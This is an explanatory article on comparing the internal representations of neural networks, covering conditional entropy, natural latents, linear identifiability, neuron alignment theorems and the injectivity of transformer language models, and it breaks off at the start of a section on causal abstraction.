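# Testing whether two neural networks' internal variables are functions of each other

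## What it means for one network's variables to be a function of another's

An artificial neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. The last list is the network's answer, such as a score for each possible label of a photograph or a probability for each possible next word. The numbers in between are the network's activations, one for each unit, or neuron, of a layer. Nobody chooses what the activations stand for. That results from training, which adjusts the weights, the multipliers inside each layer, until the final answers are good.

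Two networks that learned the same task separately may compute the same internal variables or different ones. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for neurons, and groups of neurons, in one network that matched those in another. A stricter question is whether one network's activations can be computed from the other's alone.

### Representations as matrices

To test this on real networks, researchers feed both networks the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. A layer of width d has d neurons, so its representation of each input is a vector of d activations. These vectors form the rows of a matrix with n rows and d columns, where each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) bases its survey of comparison methods on this set-up. The two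 layers may differ in width, but each row must come from the same input in both matrices. Shuffling the rows of one matrix removes the link between the networks, even though the matrix still contains the same vectors.

The columns have no such correspondence. Neuron 5 of network A has no special connection with neuron 5 of network B, because different weights can give a network the same outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this can happen. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the matrix but leaves every output the same. A layer of d neurons allows d! such orderings, and nothing in training favors one over another. If the neurons use the common ReLU rule (keep positive numbers, replace negative ones with zero), doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias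 and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. In the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, one can mix the "query" coordinates by any invertible matrix, so long as one applies the compensating matrix to the "key" coordinates.

This is a practical problem for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal variables represent. They might spend months on one model, training probes (small classifiers that read a concept off the activations) or compiling dictionaries of meaningful directions, but the next model has its own coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested reusing a dictionary across copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. A dictionary fitted to one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing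 their average. After he applied a single fitted rotation to the second copy's activations, the dictionary worked almost as well as it did on the first copy.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask the broader question of when concepts can be translated between a human and an AI at all. They study conditions that guarantee translation for latents, the unobserved variables that a model uses to explain its observations. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a post about the same idea, suggested training two AIs on the same prediction task and trying to match up their internals.

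A rotation may not be the right kind of map in general. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares image autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, across five random seeds per design. Its results are evidence against the assumption that networks trained from different seeds differ mainly by an angle-preserving map. It therefore helps to define "B is a function of A" without assuming a particular kind of map.

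### Entropy and determination

Information theory supplies one. Claude Shannon laid out the basic quantities in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits. Entropy is zero only when one value is certain. It depends only on the probabilities, so renaming the values doesn't change it, as the lecture notes in TU Graz's *Information Theory* point out. This makes entropy well suited to networks whose coordinates are arbitrary.

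Conditional entropy, H(B|A), is the average uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. For each value a, one computes the entropy of B among the cases where A = a, and then averages over the values of A in proportion to how often they occur:

H(B|A) = Σ p(a) H(B|A = a)

Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It also equals H(A) − H(A|B), so it is symmetric in A and B.

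For discrete variables, B is a function of A exactly when H(B|A) = 0. This conditional entropy is the average of H(B|A = a) over the values a, weighted by their probabilities p(a). If B = f(A), fixing A leaves one possible value of B, so every term in the average is zero. Conversely, if the average is zero, every term with p(a) > 0 must be zero, because the entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. B therefore has a single value whenever A = a, and we can define f(a) as that value. Chakrabarti (2006) gave students this proof as an exercise in *Homework 1*. The proof covers only the values of A that actually occur, which matters for neural networks because it places no condition on activations that the inputs never produced.

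If H(A|B) is also zero, then each variable determines the other, so each is an invertible recoding of the other and their entropies are equal. Equal entropies alone don't show that either variable determines the other. For example, two independent fair coin tosses have 1 bit of entropy each but share no information. This use of conditional entropy applies to discrete variables, but activations are usually treated as continuous. The continuous counterpart of conditional entropy can be negative, and a value of zero doesn't mean that one variable determines the other.

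In a small example, four inputs are equally likely. Network A's single neuron assigns them the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3. Network B's single neuron holds only the parity of that code, 0 for even and 1 for odd. Network C's two neurons hold A's code in binary.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1 |

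The entropy of A is 2 bits and that of B is 1 bit. A's code determines its parity, so H(B|A) = 0. Two equally likely codes share each parity, so H(A|B) = 1 bit. The mutual information is therefore H(B) − H(B|A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which equals H(A) − H(A|B) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

So A determines B, but B does not determine A. Mutual information alone cannot show this, because it is 1 bit in both directions. It has to be compared with the two entropies: 1 bit is all of B's entropy but only half of A's. The direction matters when reusing tools. A probe that reads parity from B can be used on A by first computing B's activation from A's. A probe that reads the full code from A cannot be used on B, because B's activation does not determine A's.

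The same asymmetry occurs inside a single network. As Almudévar and Ortega (2026) observe in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a layer's output is by construction a function of its input, but the reverse usually fails because layers discard information. Two variables computed from the same input need not be functions of each other either. B's neuron and the first neuron of C are both functions of the same input, yet they share no information, because knowing that a code is even doesn't help predict whether it is in the lower or upper half.

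Measured values of H(B|A) are seldom exactly zero, so Wentworth and Lorell require only that H(B|A) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number of bits. If B gave the wrong parity in a random 1% of cases, H(B|A) would be about 0.08 bits, and most people would still say that A more or less determines B.

### Determination, simple translation, shared geometry and shared use

Saying that two networks "learned the same thing" could mean that some function links their variables, that a simple function links them, or that their representations have the same geometry. People often confuse these claims, but networks A and C are enough to show that they are different.

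A and C determine each other, since both hold the full code. A is a linear function of C, equal to twice C's first neuron plus its second. The map from A back to C is nonlinear, and the best linear prediction of the code's last binary digit from A's single number explains only 20% of that digit's variance. The digit is the parity, which is also what network B holds, so a linear test would show only a weak relationship between A and B even though H(B|A) is exactly zero.

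A test that allows any function at all is too easy to pass. Activations are finely graded numbers, so a layer can give every input a different vector. When it does, the vector identifies the input, and anything that any network computes from those inputs is a function of that layer. This includes the activations of an untrained network with random weights. The function may be nothing better than a giant lookup table. Most tests therefore look for a function in a stated class, such as rotations, linear maps or small networks, and the result depends on which class the tester picks.

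Geometry concerns the distances and angles between a network's representations of different inputs. In network A, input 2 is 1 unit from input 3 and 2 units from input 4. In network C the order flips, with input 2 being 1 unit from input 4 and about 1.4 from input 3. The two networks hold the same information but differ in which inputs are closer together. Researchers must choose whether to count this as a difference. Rotations preserve distances and angles, but invertible linear maps in general do not. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), the paper behind the widely used CKA score, argues that a similarity score should stay the same under rotation and uniform rescaling but change under other linear maps. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides existing measures roughly into methods that fit an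 explicit map between the two sets of neurons and methods that compare tables of input-to-input similarities without producing such a map.

If every distance matches exactly, a rotation (possibly with a reflection and a shift) maps one set of points onto the other, so each network's variables determine the other's on those inputs. Near-perfect agreement doesn't guarantee this. If network C's first neuron ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, and a second network had only that neuron, the distance between any two inputs would differ by at most 1 unit on a scale of 100, and a geometric score would be close to its maximum. But the second network would have lost the parity completely, which is half of the information.

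A fourth question is whether the later layers of the two networks use the variable in the same way. Network A's code contains the parity, but the rest of the network may not use it. We can't tell from the matrix of activations, so we have to change the variable and see whether the output changes.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the geometry of a hidden layer need not reflect the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families that agree on the task but compute different functions on other inputs, and the similarity tables of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. They then took a network from one family, added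 a hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated it, and rescaled the copies. These changes can't affect the output, but they moved the hidden layer's geometry towards that of the other family. With enough of these idle neurons, two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated geometry, and two that compute different functions can have highly correlated geometry. The networks in the experiment were very small, but idle neurons can be added to a network of any size. The enlarged layer still determines the original one, since dropping the extra columns recovers it.

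McCann's experiments with language models suggest the same. He transferred both dictionaries and steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's activations to push its output in some direction. The rotation that made the dictionaries work did not reliably work for the steering vectors. In Pythia-70m, the transferred vectors consistently pushed the output in the wrong direction.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations carry the same information about the input, they carry the same information about every task whose answer is a function of the input. The converse fails because two networks can keep the same task-relevant information but discard different irrelevant details. The result concerns what a perfect decoder could extract from each representation, so it is weaker than a claim about what the network's own later layers do extract.

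Tests of these claims can also mislead for reasons mostly unrelated to what the networks compute. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, a linear map can usually fit any target perfectly. Klabunde and colleagues relay the criticism that, in that case, a score invariant to invertible linear maps treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. The choice of inputs can also change the result. If the example above had used only inputs 1 and 2, A and B would have determined each other. Finally, estimating H(B|A) directly from observed frequencies tends to give too low a value in small samples, and gives exactly zero when no value of A occurs twice, even if B is pure noise.

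## Theory: when two models must share a variable

A proof avoids such estimation problems. If a theorem shows that all pairs of models meeting certain conditions must share a variable, a researcher can check those conditions instead of estimating H(B|A) from activations. Several theorems have this form, but they differ in their conditions and in the kind of sharing they establish, which ranges from an arbitrary function between two variables to a match between individual neurons.

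### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same data. The data have at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a photograph or two stretches of a text. Each agent explains the data with their own latent variable. The two models must assign the same probability to every possible value of X₁ and X₂, but their latents can be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob picks.

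Both latents must satisfy mediation, meaning that the two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, are independent given the latent. For example, if the data are many rolls of a die with an unknown bias, the bias mediates, because someone who knows it learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones. The mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|L), is the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still share given the latent L.

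Alice's latent also has to be redundant, meaning that each part of the data determines it on its own. Allowing for small errors, H(L|X₁) ≤ ε and H(L|X₂) ≤ ε. A bicycle's color is redundant across small patches of a picture of it to the extent that any one patch reveals the color. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

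The main theorem is that a mediating latent M determines every redundant latent R. R can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is information the two parts share. M accounts for everything they share, so it must determine R.

The proof needs only standard inequalities, as *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* shows. One version starts by splitting the uncertainty about R given M into what X₁ would resolve and what it would not:

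H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁)

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), which is at most ε. As for I(R;X₁|M), X₂ nearly determines R, so R can tell us little about X₁ that X₂ does not. Given M, X₂ tells us almost nothing about X₁. This makes I(R;X₁|M) at most the mediation error plus H(R|X₂). Adding up,

H(R|M) ≤ mediation error + 2ε

Bob's latent mediates by assumption and Alice's natural latent is redundant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other, up to the same small error.

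The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent. This is a useless explanation of the data, but it does mediate, because X₁ has no uncertainty left once we know it. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob picks, it must be a function of X₁ and of X₂, which is redundancy. We must separately assume that Alice's latent mediates, since otherwise she could pick a constant, which is a function of everything and explains nothing.

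The redundancy condition is necessary only because Bob can choose any mediating latent, however strange. Two networks with the same design and training data are more constrained. They may well share variables that are not redundant across any two parts of the input, and so fail the condition, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### The coin example

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

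The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it and the second batch usually has the same median. The two medians are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell computed the remaining uncertainty, H(R|X₂), as 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first batch's median is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

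With a mediation error of zero and ε = 0.058, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose because it allows for an error in both batches. The first batch has none, so a bound of 0.058 bits is enough. The uncertainty calculated directly is about 0.04 bits, because the bias predicts a batch somewhat better than another 1,000 flips do.

In this example, if one network stored the bias and another stored the median, we could compute the median from the bias but not the reverse. The median is not a natural latent, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 give the same median but very different batches.

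Wentworth and Lorell offer the bias of a die as an intuitive example of a natural latent, but *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) quantifies its error. A second run of rolls doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, so it adds about half a bit of information about the exact bias, however long the runs are. Rounding the bias to a coarser value makes it easier to recover from one run, but the rounded value no longer explains everything that the runs have in common.

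This trade-off is typical of noisy data. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) puts the same fair coin toss in both X₁ and X₂, then replaces the copy in X₂ with a fresh toss 1% of the time. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but no variable other than a constant is now an exact function of each part, so the exact natural latent no longer exists. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the post on exact prices shows that a latent that mediates exactly must leave at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits unrecoverable from one part or the other. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the two variables become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical. Half a bit is a lot for a yes-or-no concept but very little for a variable with 20 bits of entropy.

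### What one would have to measure in two networks

To use the theorem to show that network B's variable M determines network A's variable R, we first need a way to split each input into X₁ and X₂, such as the first and second halves of a document. The choice of split matters because a variable can be redundant across two halves of a document but not across two neighboring words. Wentworth and Lorell recommend a few large parts over many small ones, such as two batches of 500 for 1,000 die rolls, because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

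Redundancy is the easiest condition to test. One trains a predictor of R from X₁ alone and another from X₂ alone, then measures each predictor's average log loss on new documents. If R is discrete, each loss is (apart from sampling error) an upper bound on the conditional entropy of R given that predictor's input, so low losses for both are good evidence for redundancy. A high loss might only mean that the predictor is bad.

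Mediation is harder to test. The error I(X₁;X₂|M) is the improvement in predicting the second half from adding the first half to M. This improvement is a small difference between two large entropies, so an imperfect predictor can make the estimate too high or too low. Sometimes a network's architecture guarantees mediation. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries information forward only in a single state vector. Its predictions for the second half depend on the first half only through that vector, so the state mediates exactly under the network's own distribution. In a transformer, later positions can use the activations at all earlier ones, so the activations at one position need not mediate.

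Finally, the two networks must have the same distribution over X₁ and X₂. Language models assign a probability to any text, so their distributions can be compared directly. An ordinary image classifier only assigns probabilities to labels, so it has no distribution over images to compare.

We can avoid this last condition by measuring redundancy and mediation over the same collection of real inputs. R and M then belong to one joint distribution, and the proof above holds without requiring the networks to agree. The conditions now concern the data and the activations, not what each network predicts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, suggests rebuilding the theory in roughly this way, around a single true distribution.

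If both networks are available, one could try to estimate H(R|M) directly, so the theorem is more useful when network B is not available. Redundancy depends only on R and the data, so if R passes the redundancy test, a mediating variable in any network determines R, including in networks that nobody has trained yet.

This guarantee is less informative for high-dimensional layers. If a layer of network B gives every input a different vector, that vector determines both X₁ and X₂, so the layer mediates perfectly. It also determines R, but possibly only through the giant lookup table of the previous section. One remedy is to require that M also be redundant, meaning that it can be recovered from either half of a document. Such a variable can't identify the whole document unless each half already does.

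Real networks also have many latents, some relevant to the whole input and others to small parts of it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this case. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains that the theory labels each latent with the set of observables it contributes to. If two models are both perfectly organized by the theory's standard, each latent in one is a function of the latents in the other that contribute to at least the same observables. The agreement of two natural latents is a special case of this result.

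### Near-agreement and the withdrawn proof

Wentworth and Lorell's bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob's distributions are identical. The post on tiny mixtures shows that if the distributions are only close, their natural latents can be very different. In its example, a channel has an input X₁ and an output X₂, each a million bits long. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is nearly certain that the two are independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant is one for Bob, since independent variables share no information. Both latents have errors of around a billionth of a bit.

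The KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, is the average number of bits of evidence that a sample from one gives against the other. Here it is about 50 bits in each direction, even though the latents differ by a million bits.

Arguably, 50 bits is not small, and Alice and Bob should have different concepts because their beliefs differ so much. A commenter on the post compared them to scientists who rethink a whole field after one decisive experiment. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* notes that the agents could settle their disagreement by experiment. But a comparison of average losses could easily miss the disagreement, because 50 bits spread over two million bits of data is a tiny gap.

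There are partial fixes. The post on tiny mixtures constructs particular natural latents whose implications for the data stay similar when the distributions are similar, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. Another version of the theory gives both agents a universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis. In that version, a difference between the agents' priors only adds to the error.

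A second problem concerned a looser type of natural latent, called stochastic. Someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about such a latent from X₂, and vice versa, but X₁ need not determine the latent. A commenter gave the example of a room's temperature, a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples. If the mirror and the skin react at the same temperature, you learn the same thing about the temperature from either, but not its exact value. Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in a dataset, because you can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

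In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it, and the post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now opens with a correction. The paper's translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, because it uses deterministic latents throughout.

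The result turned out to be true. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked in the proof language Lean. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* proves that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1771 times that of any stochastic one. Others soon lowered this factor to 96, showed that it can't be below about 1.95, and proved a version for any number of observables. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent needs a total error of at most about 0.001 bits to guarantee a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits. If the smallest possible factor is near 2, as Lorell expects, an error of 0.05 bits would be enough.

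### Equal outputs and linear maps

Natural latents guarantee that some function exists, but it may be arbitrarily complicated. A stronger result holds for the last layer of many networks. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that if two networks in a certain family have equal output distributions, their last-layer representations differ only by a linear map.

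In this family, the network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of width m, and has a vector g(y) for every possible label y. The probability of a label depends on the dot product of the two:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Language models such as GPT-2 fit this description, with x as the preceding text and y as the next token. So do many image classifiers.

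To see why the result holds, pick a reference label y₀ and compare every other label with it:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second network, with vectors f′(x) and g′(y) of the same width, gives every label the same probability as the first on every input. The left side is the same for both networks, so the right sides are equal. If there are m labels whose vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we get m equations. Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A is a matrix that does not depend on x.

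This requires a "diversity" condition, which says that the vectors for the inputs and those for the labels must each span all m dimensions. There must also be more labels than dimensions. A language model like GPT-2 can easily meet the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and a much smaller width. A classifier with ten labels and a last layer of several hundred neurons has too few labels to meet it.

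If two last layers meet the conditions and a linear map still fits badly, the networks' outputs must differ on some inputs. A good fit doesn't show that the outputs are the same, because the label vectors also have to match. Outputs are never exactly equal in practice, so Roeder and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on datasets of different sizes. They found that representations came closer to differing by a linear map as the networks and datasets grew.

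In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small KL divergence between two networks' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are similar. For example, a network could have a two-dimensional last layer where the label vectors point in different directions around a circle and the inputs of each class cluster near their own label's vector. A second network could have the same labels in a different order around the circle, with each cluster moved along with its label. Both networks would give every input the same most likely label but rank the other labels differently, because the labels have different neighbors. No linear map takes one arrangement to the other.

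Lengthening all the label vectors in both networks makes each network more confident in its top label. The other labels' probabilities shrink towards zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with them, but the positions of the inputs do not change. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related the two representations, never rose above 0.001.

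The proof of the linear result shows what went wrong. It uses the log-probabilities of enough labels to determine every dimension, including labels to which the network assigns almost no probability. KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it nearly ignores those labels. For the same reason, two classifiers can have near-perfect loss on data with one correct label per input even though no linear map relates their representations.

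Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence that near-equal outputs don't imply them, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes the order of the clusters unusually important.

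Nielsen and colleagues then defined a different distance between outputs, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels. Unlikely labels count fully in this distance. They proved that if the distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2mε, where m is the layer's dimension. That measure allows only certain invertible linear maps between the networks. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional layer but 0.0005 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

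They also tested the effect of width by training networks to classify points in a plane by their angle. They trained 20 networks at each of five hidden-layer widths between 16 and 256, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations, with less variation between runs. The last layer always had two dimensions, so its dimensionality can't explain the trend. These were small networks on an artificial task, but the result agrees with what Roeder and colleagues found.

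### Hard tasks and individual neurons

Both papers deal only with the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves results about earlier layers under strong assumptions. The name comes from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more alike the solutions will be.

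They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant shift takes one network's layer to the other's, from strong alignment, where each neuron in one network matches a single neuron in the other up to rescaling. Their first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, weak alignment at two adjacent layers, measured before the nonlinear step, implies strong alignment.

The argument is easiest to follow for ReLU neurons. Each neuron switches on at a set of inputs called its boundary, and the next layer's activations change slope there. A linear map can't remove a change of slope or move it to other inputs. If the next layers of the two networks differ only by a linear map, their slopes must change at the same inputs, so the neurons causing these changes must have the same boundaries.

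This only works for neurons that the network uses, meaning that some inputs lie on each side of the boundary and the next layer uses the neuron's output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of such neurons that a layer needs to reach a given loss. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires at least 60, at least 60% of the neurons must match. For an easier task that requires only 5, the guarantee drops to 5%.

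Their second set of theorems assumes weak alignment only at the last layer and works backwards. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron in a layer duplicates what others do, strong alignment follows at the layer before. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, which they call zippering. The exceptions occupy a set of weights with zero volume, so randomly chosen weights would never be one of them. But training does not choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi say it remains to be shown whether trained networks avoid the exceptions and whether they are minimal.

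Minimality looks like the more doubtful assumption. It rules out idle and duplicated neurons like those that Theiss and colleagues added to their networks. Yamins and Nayebi accept that such neurons can dominate similarity scores based on geometry, including CKA, even when the underlying neurons match. They show how to remove the redundant part before comparing the networks.

In transformers, they find that individual neurons can align inside the MLP blocks, which apply an ordinary nonlinear step to each neuron. The residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, has no preferred axes of this kind, so the theory supports only weak alignment there.

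### Comparing the theorems

| Result | Conditions | What follows | If the conditions hold only roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | Same distribution over X₁ and X₂; both latents mediate; Alice's is redundant | Bob's latent determines Alice's | Small errors in mediation and redundancy do little harm; a small difference between distributions can do a lot |
| Linear identifiability | Same label probabilities on all inputs; same width; diversity | An invertible linear map between last layers | Fails for a small KL divergence; holds for a small enough log-probability distance |
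| Weak to strong alignment | Linear maps at two adjacent layers; a task that needs many neurons | The neurons in use match up to scale | Most still match if the linear fit is close enough |
| Zippering | A linear map at the last layer; minimal networks; no exceptional weights | Neurons match in the earlier layers | The bound can weaken with every layer |

Only the natural-latent theorem applies to variables from networks with entirely different architectures, because it does not refer to layers or neurons. It does not show how hard the translation would be to find or compute. The other results give a simple map, but they constrain the architecture.

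In principle, one could combine the last three results. Two networks with equal outputs would have linearly related last layers, and zippering would then extend the match back towards the input, neuron by neuron. But this requires outputs that are exactly equal, or close even on very unlikely labels. Zippering also multiplies any error at the last layer by a factor for each layer it passes through, and the theory doesn't guarantee that those factors are small. For a middle layer of a large network with spare neurons, we can't use any of these theorems to predict whether a second network will have the same variables.

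## Theory: why the class of allowed functions decides the answer

Those theorems don't cover the middle layers of large networks, so researchers have to compare such layers by measurement. The most general test would be whether any function computes B's activations from A's. For language models, such a function almost always exists, even if neither network has learned anything.

### When every prompt gets its own vector

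If a layer of network A gives each input a different vector, that vector determines the activations of any layer in network B, though possibly only through a giant lookup table. If the layer in B also gives each input a different vector, each layer determines the other.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-style language models, separate their inputs in this way. With probability one, a network with random initial weights gives different prompts different final vectors at the last token, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. The vectors at all positions in an earlier layer, taken together, must also differ between prompts, because the network computes the last vector from them.

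The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic because every component of the network is, which means roughly that a power series describes it near each point. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. For example, if the prompts first differ at some early word, an attention head at the last position can be made to attend almost entirely to that word. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. Training doesn't merge them either, because a gradient step can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none.

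A theorem about real numbers does not establish how far apart the vectors are, and computers store so few digits that two very close vectors could be rounded to the same value. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors. They counted any pair closer than 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

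They also recovered the text from a layer's vectors at every position. Their algorithm works through the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. One could translate between any two language models this way, by decoding the prompt from one model's activations and running the other model on it. The translation would be exact whether or not the two models use the same concepts.

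The same is true of the information-theoretic quantities. With 100,000 equally likely prompts, each model's representation has an entropy of log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The conditional entropies H(B|A) and H(A|B) are both zero, and the mutual information is about 16.6 bits. These values are the same for two good models, for a good and a bad one, and for two models with random weights.

Injectivity fails if two tokens have exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the network's input), because swapping them doesn't change the activations. The proof also excludes non-analytic operations such as ReLU and quantization, which rounds numbers to a few bits, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. The theorem covers only vectors that come from prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026)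 points out that a transformer isn't invertible on arbitrary inputs, because components such as normalization layers map some different vectors to the same output. Nikolaou and colleagues don't settle whether image networks are injective. A researcher with a particular set of inputs can check whether any two of them have the same activations.

The trivial pass mainly affects whole layers. A variable R with only a few possible values, such as one activation rounded to "high" or "low", has to take the same value on many inputs, so testing whether R determines something else is informative. Testing whether a whole layer determines R is still uninformative, because the layer determines everything.

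### Infinite mutual information

Treating the inputs as continuous makes the problem worse. Suppose A is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and B is an exact copy of it. If we round both to n binary digits, each has n bits of entropy, and they share all n. Rounding can only lose information, so the original variables share at least n bits for every n, which means they share infinitely many.

Infinite mutual information doesn't show that two variables determine each other. If A has two independent continuous coordinates and B copies only one of them, their mutual information is infinite, but B doesn't determine A's other coordinate.

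*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves a similar result for real networks. If the input is continuous and the neurons use common activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. An estimator still returns a finite number, but that number depends mostly on the estimator and the dataset.

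Noise makes the true value finite. If A is Gaussian with variance 1, and B is A plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

I(A;B) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

This is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1, 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01 and 10 bits for σ = 0.001. If the noise is added only to make the answer finite, the choice of σ therefore determines the answer. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that the noise should be part of the network's own operation. The network then can't pass on finer detail, so the finite value describes the network itself.

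The other option is to sort activations into bins. With bins of width 0.1, an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1 has about 3.3 bits of entropy. If we double the activation and halve the outgoing weight, the network computes the same outputs, but the entropy rises to 4.3 bits. The result depends on the coordinates, which using entropy was supposed to avoid. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that estimates for deterministic networks often describe the geometry of the activations and not their information. It finds that this is also true of networks with additive noise when the inputs are continuous.

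### Interventions do not remove the problem

A stricter test would also change the activations and check what the network does next. Causal abstraction is a framework for such tests. It compares a network with an algorithm, meaning a set of variables each computed from earlier ones, and tests whether the two respond in the same way when someone changes a variable.

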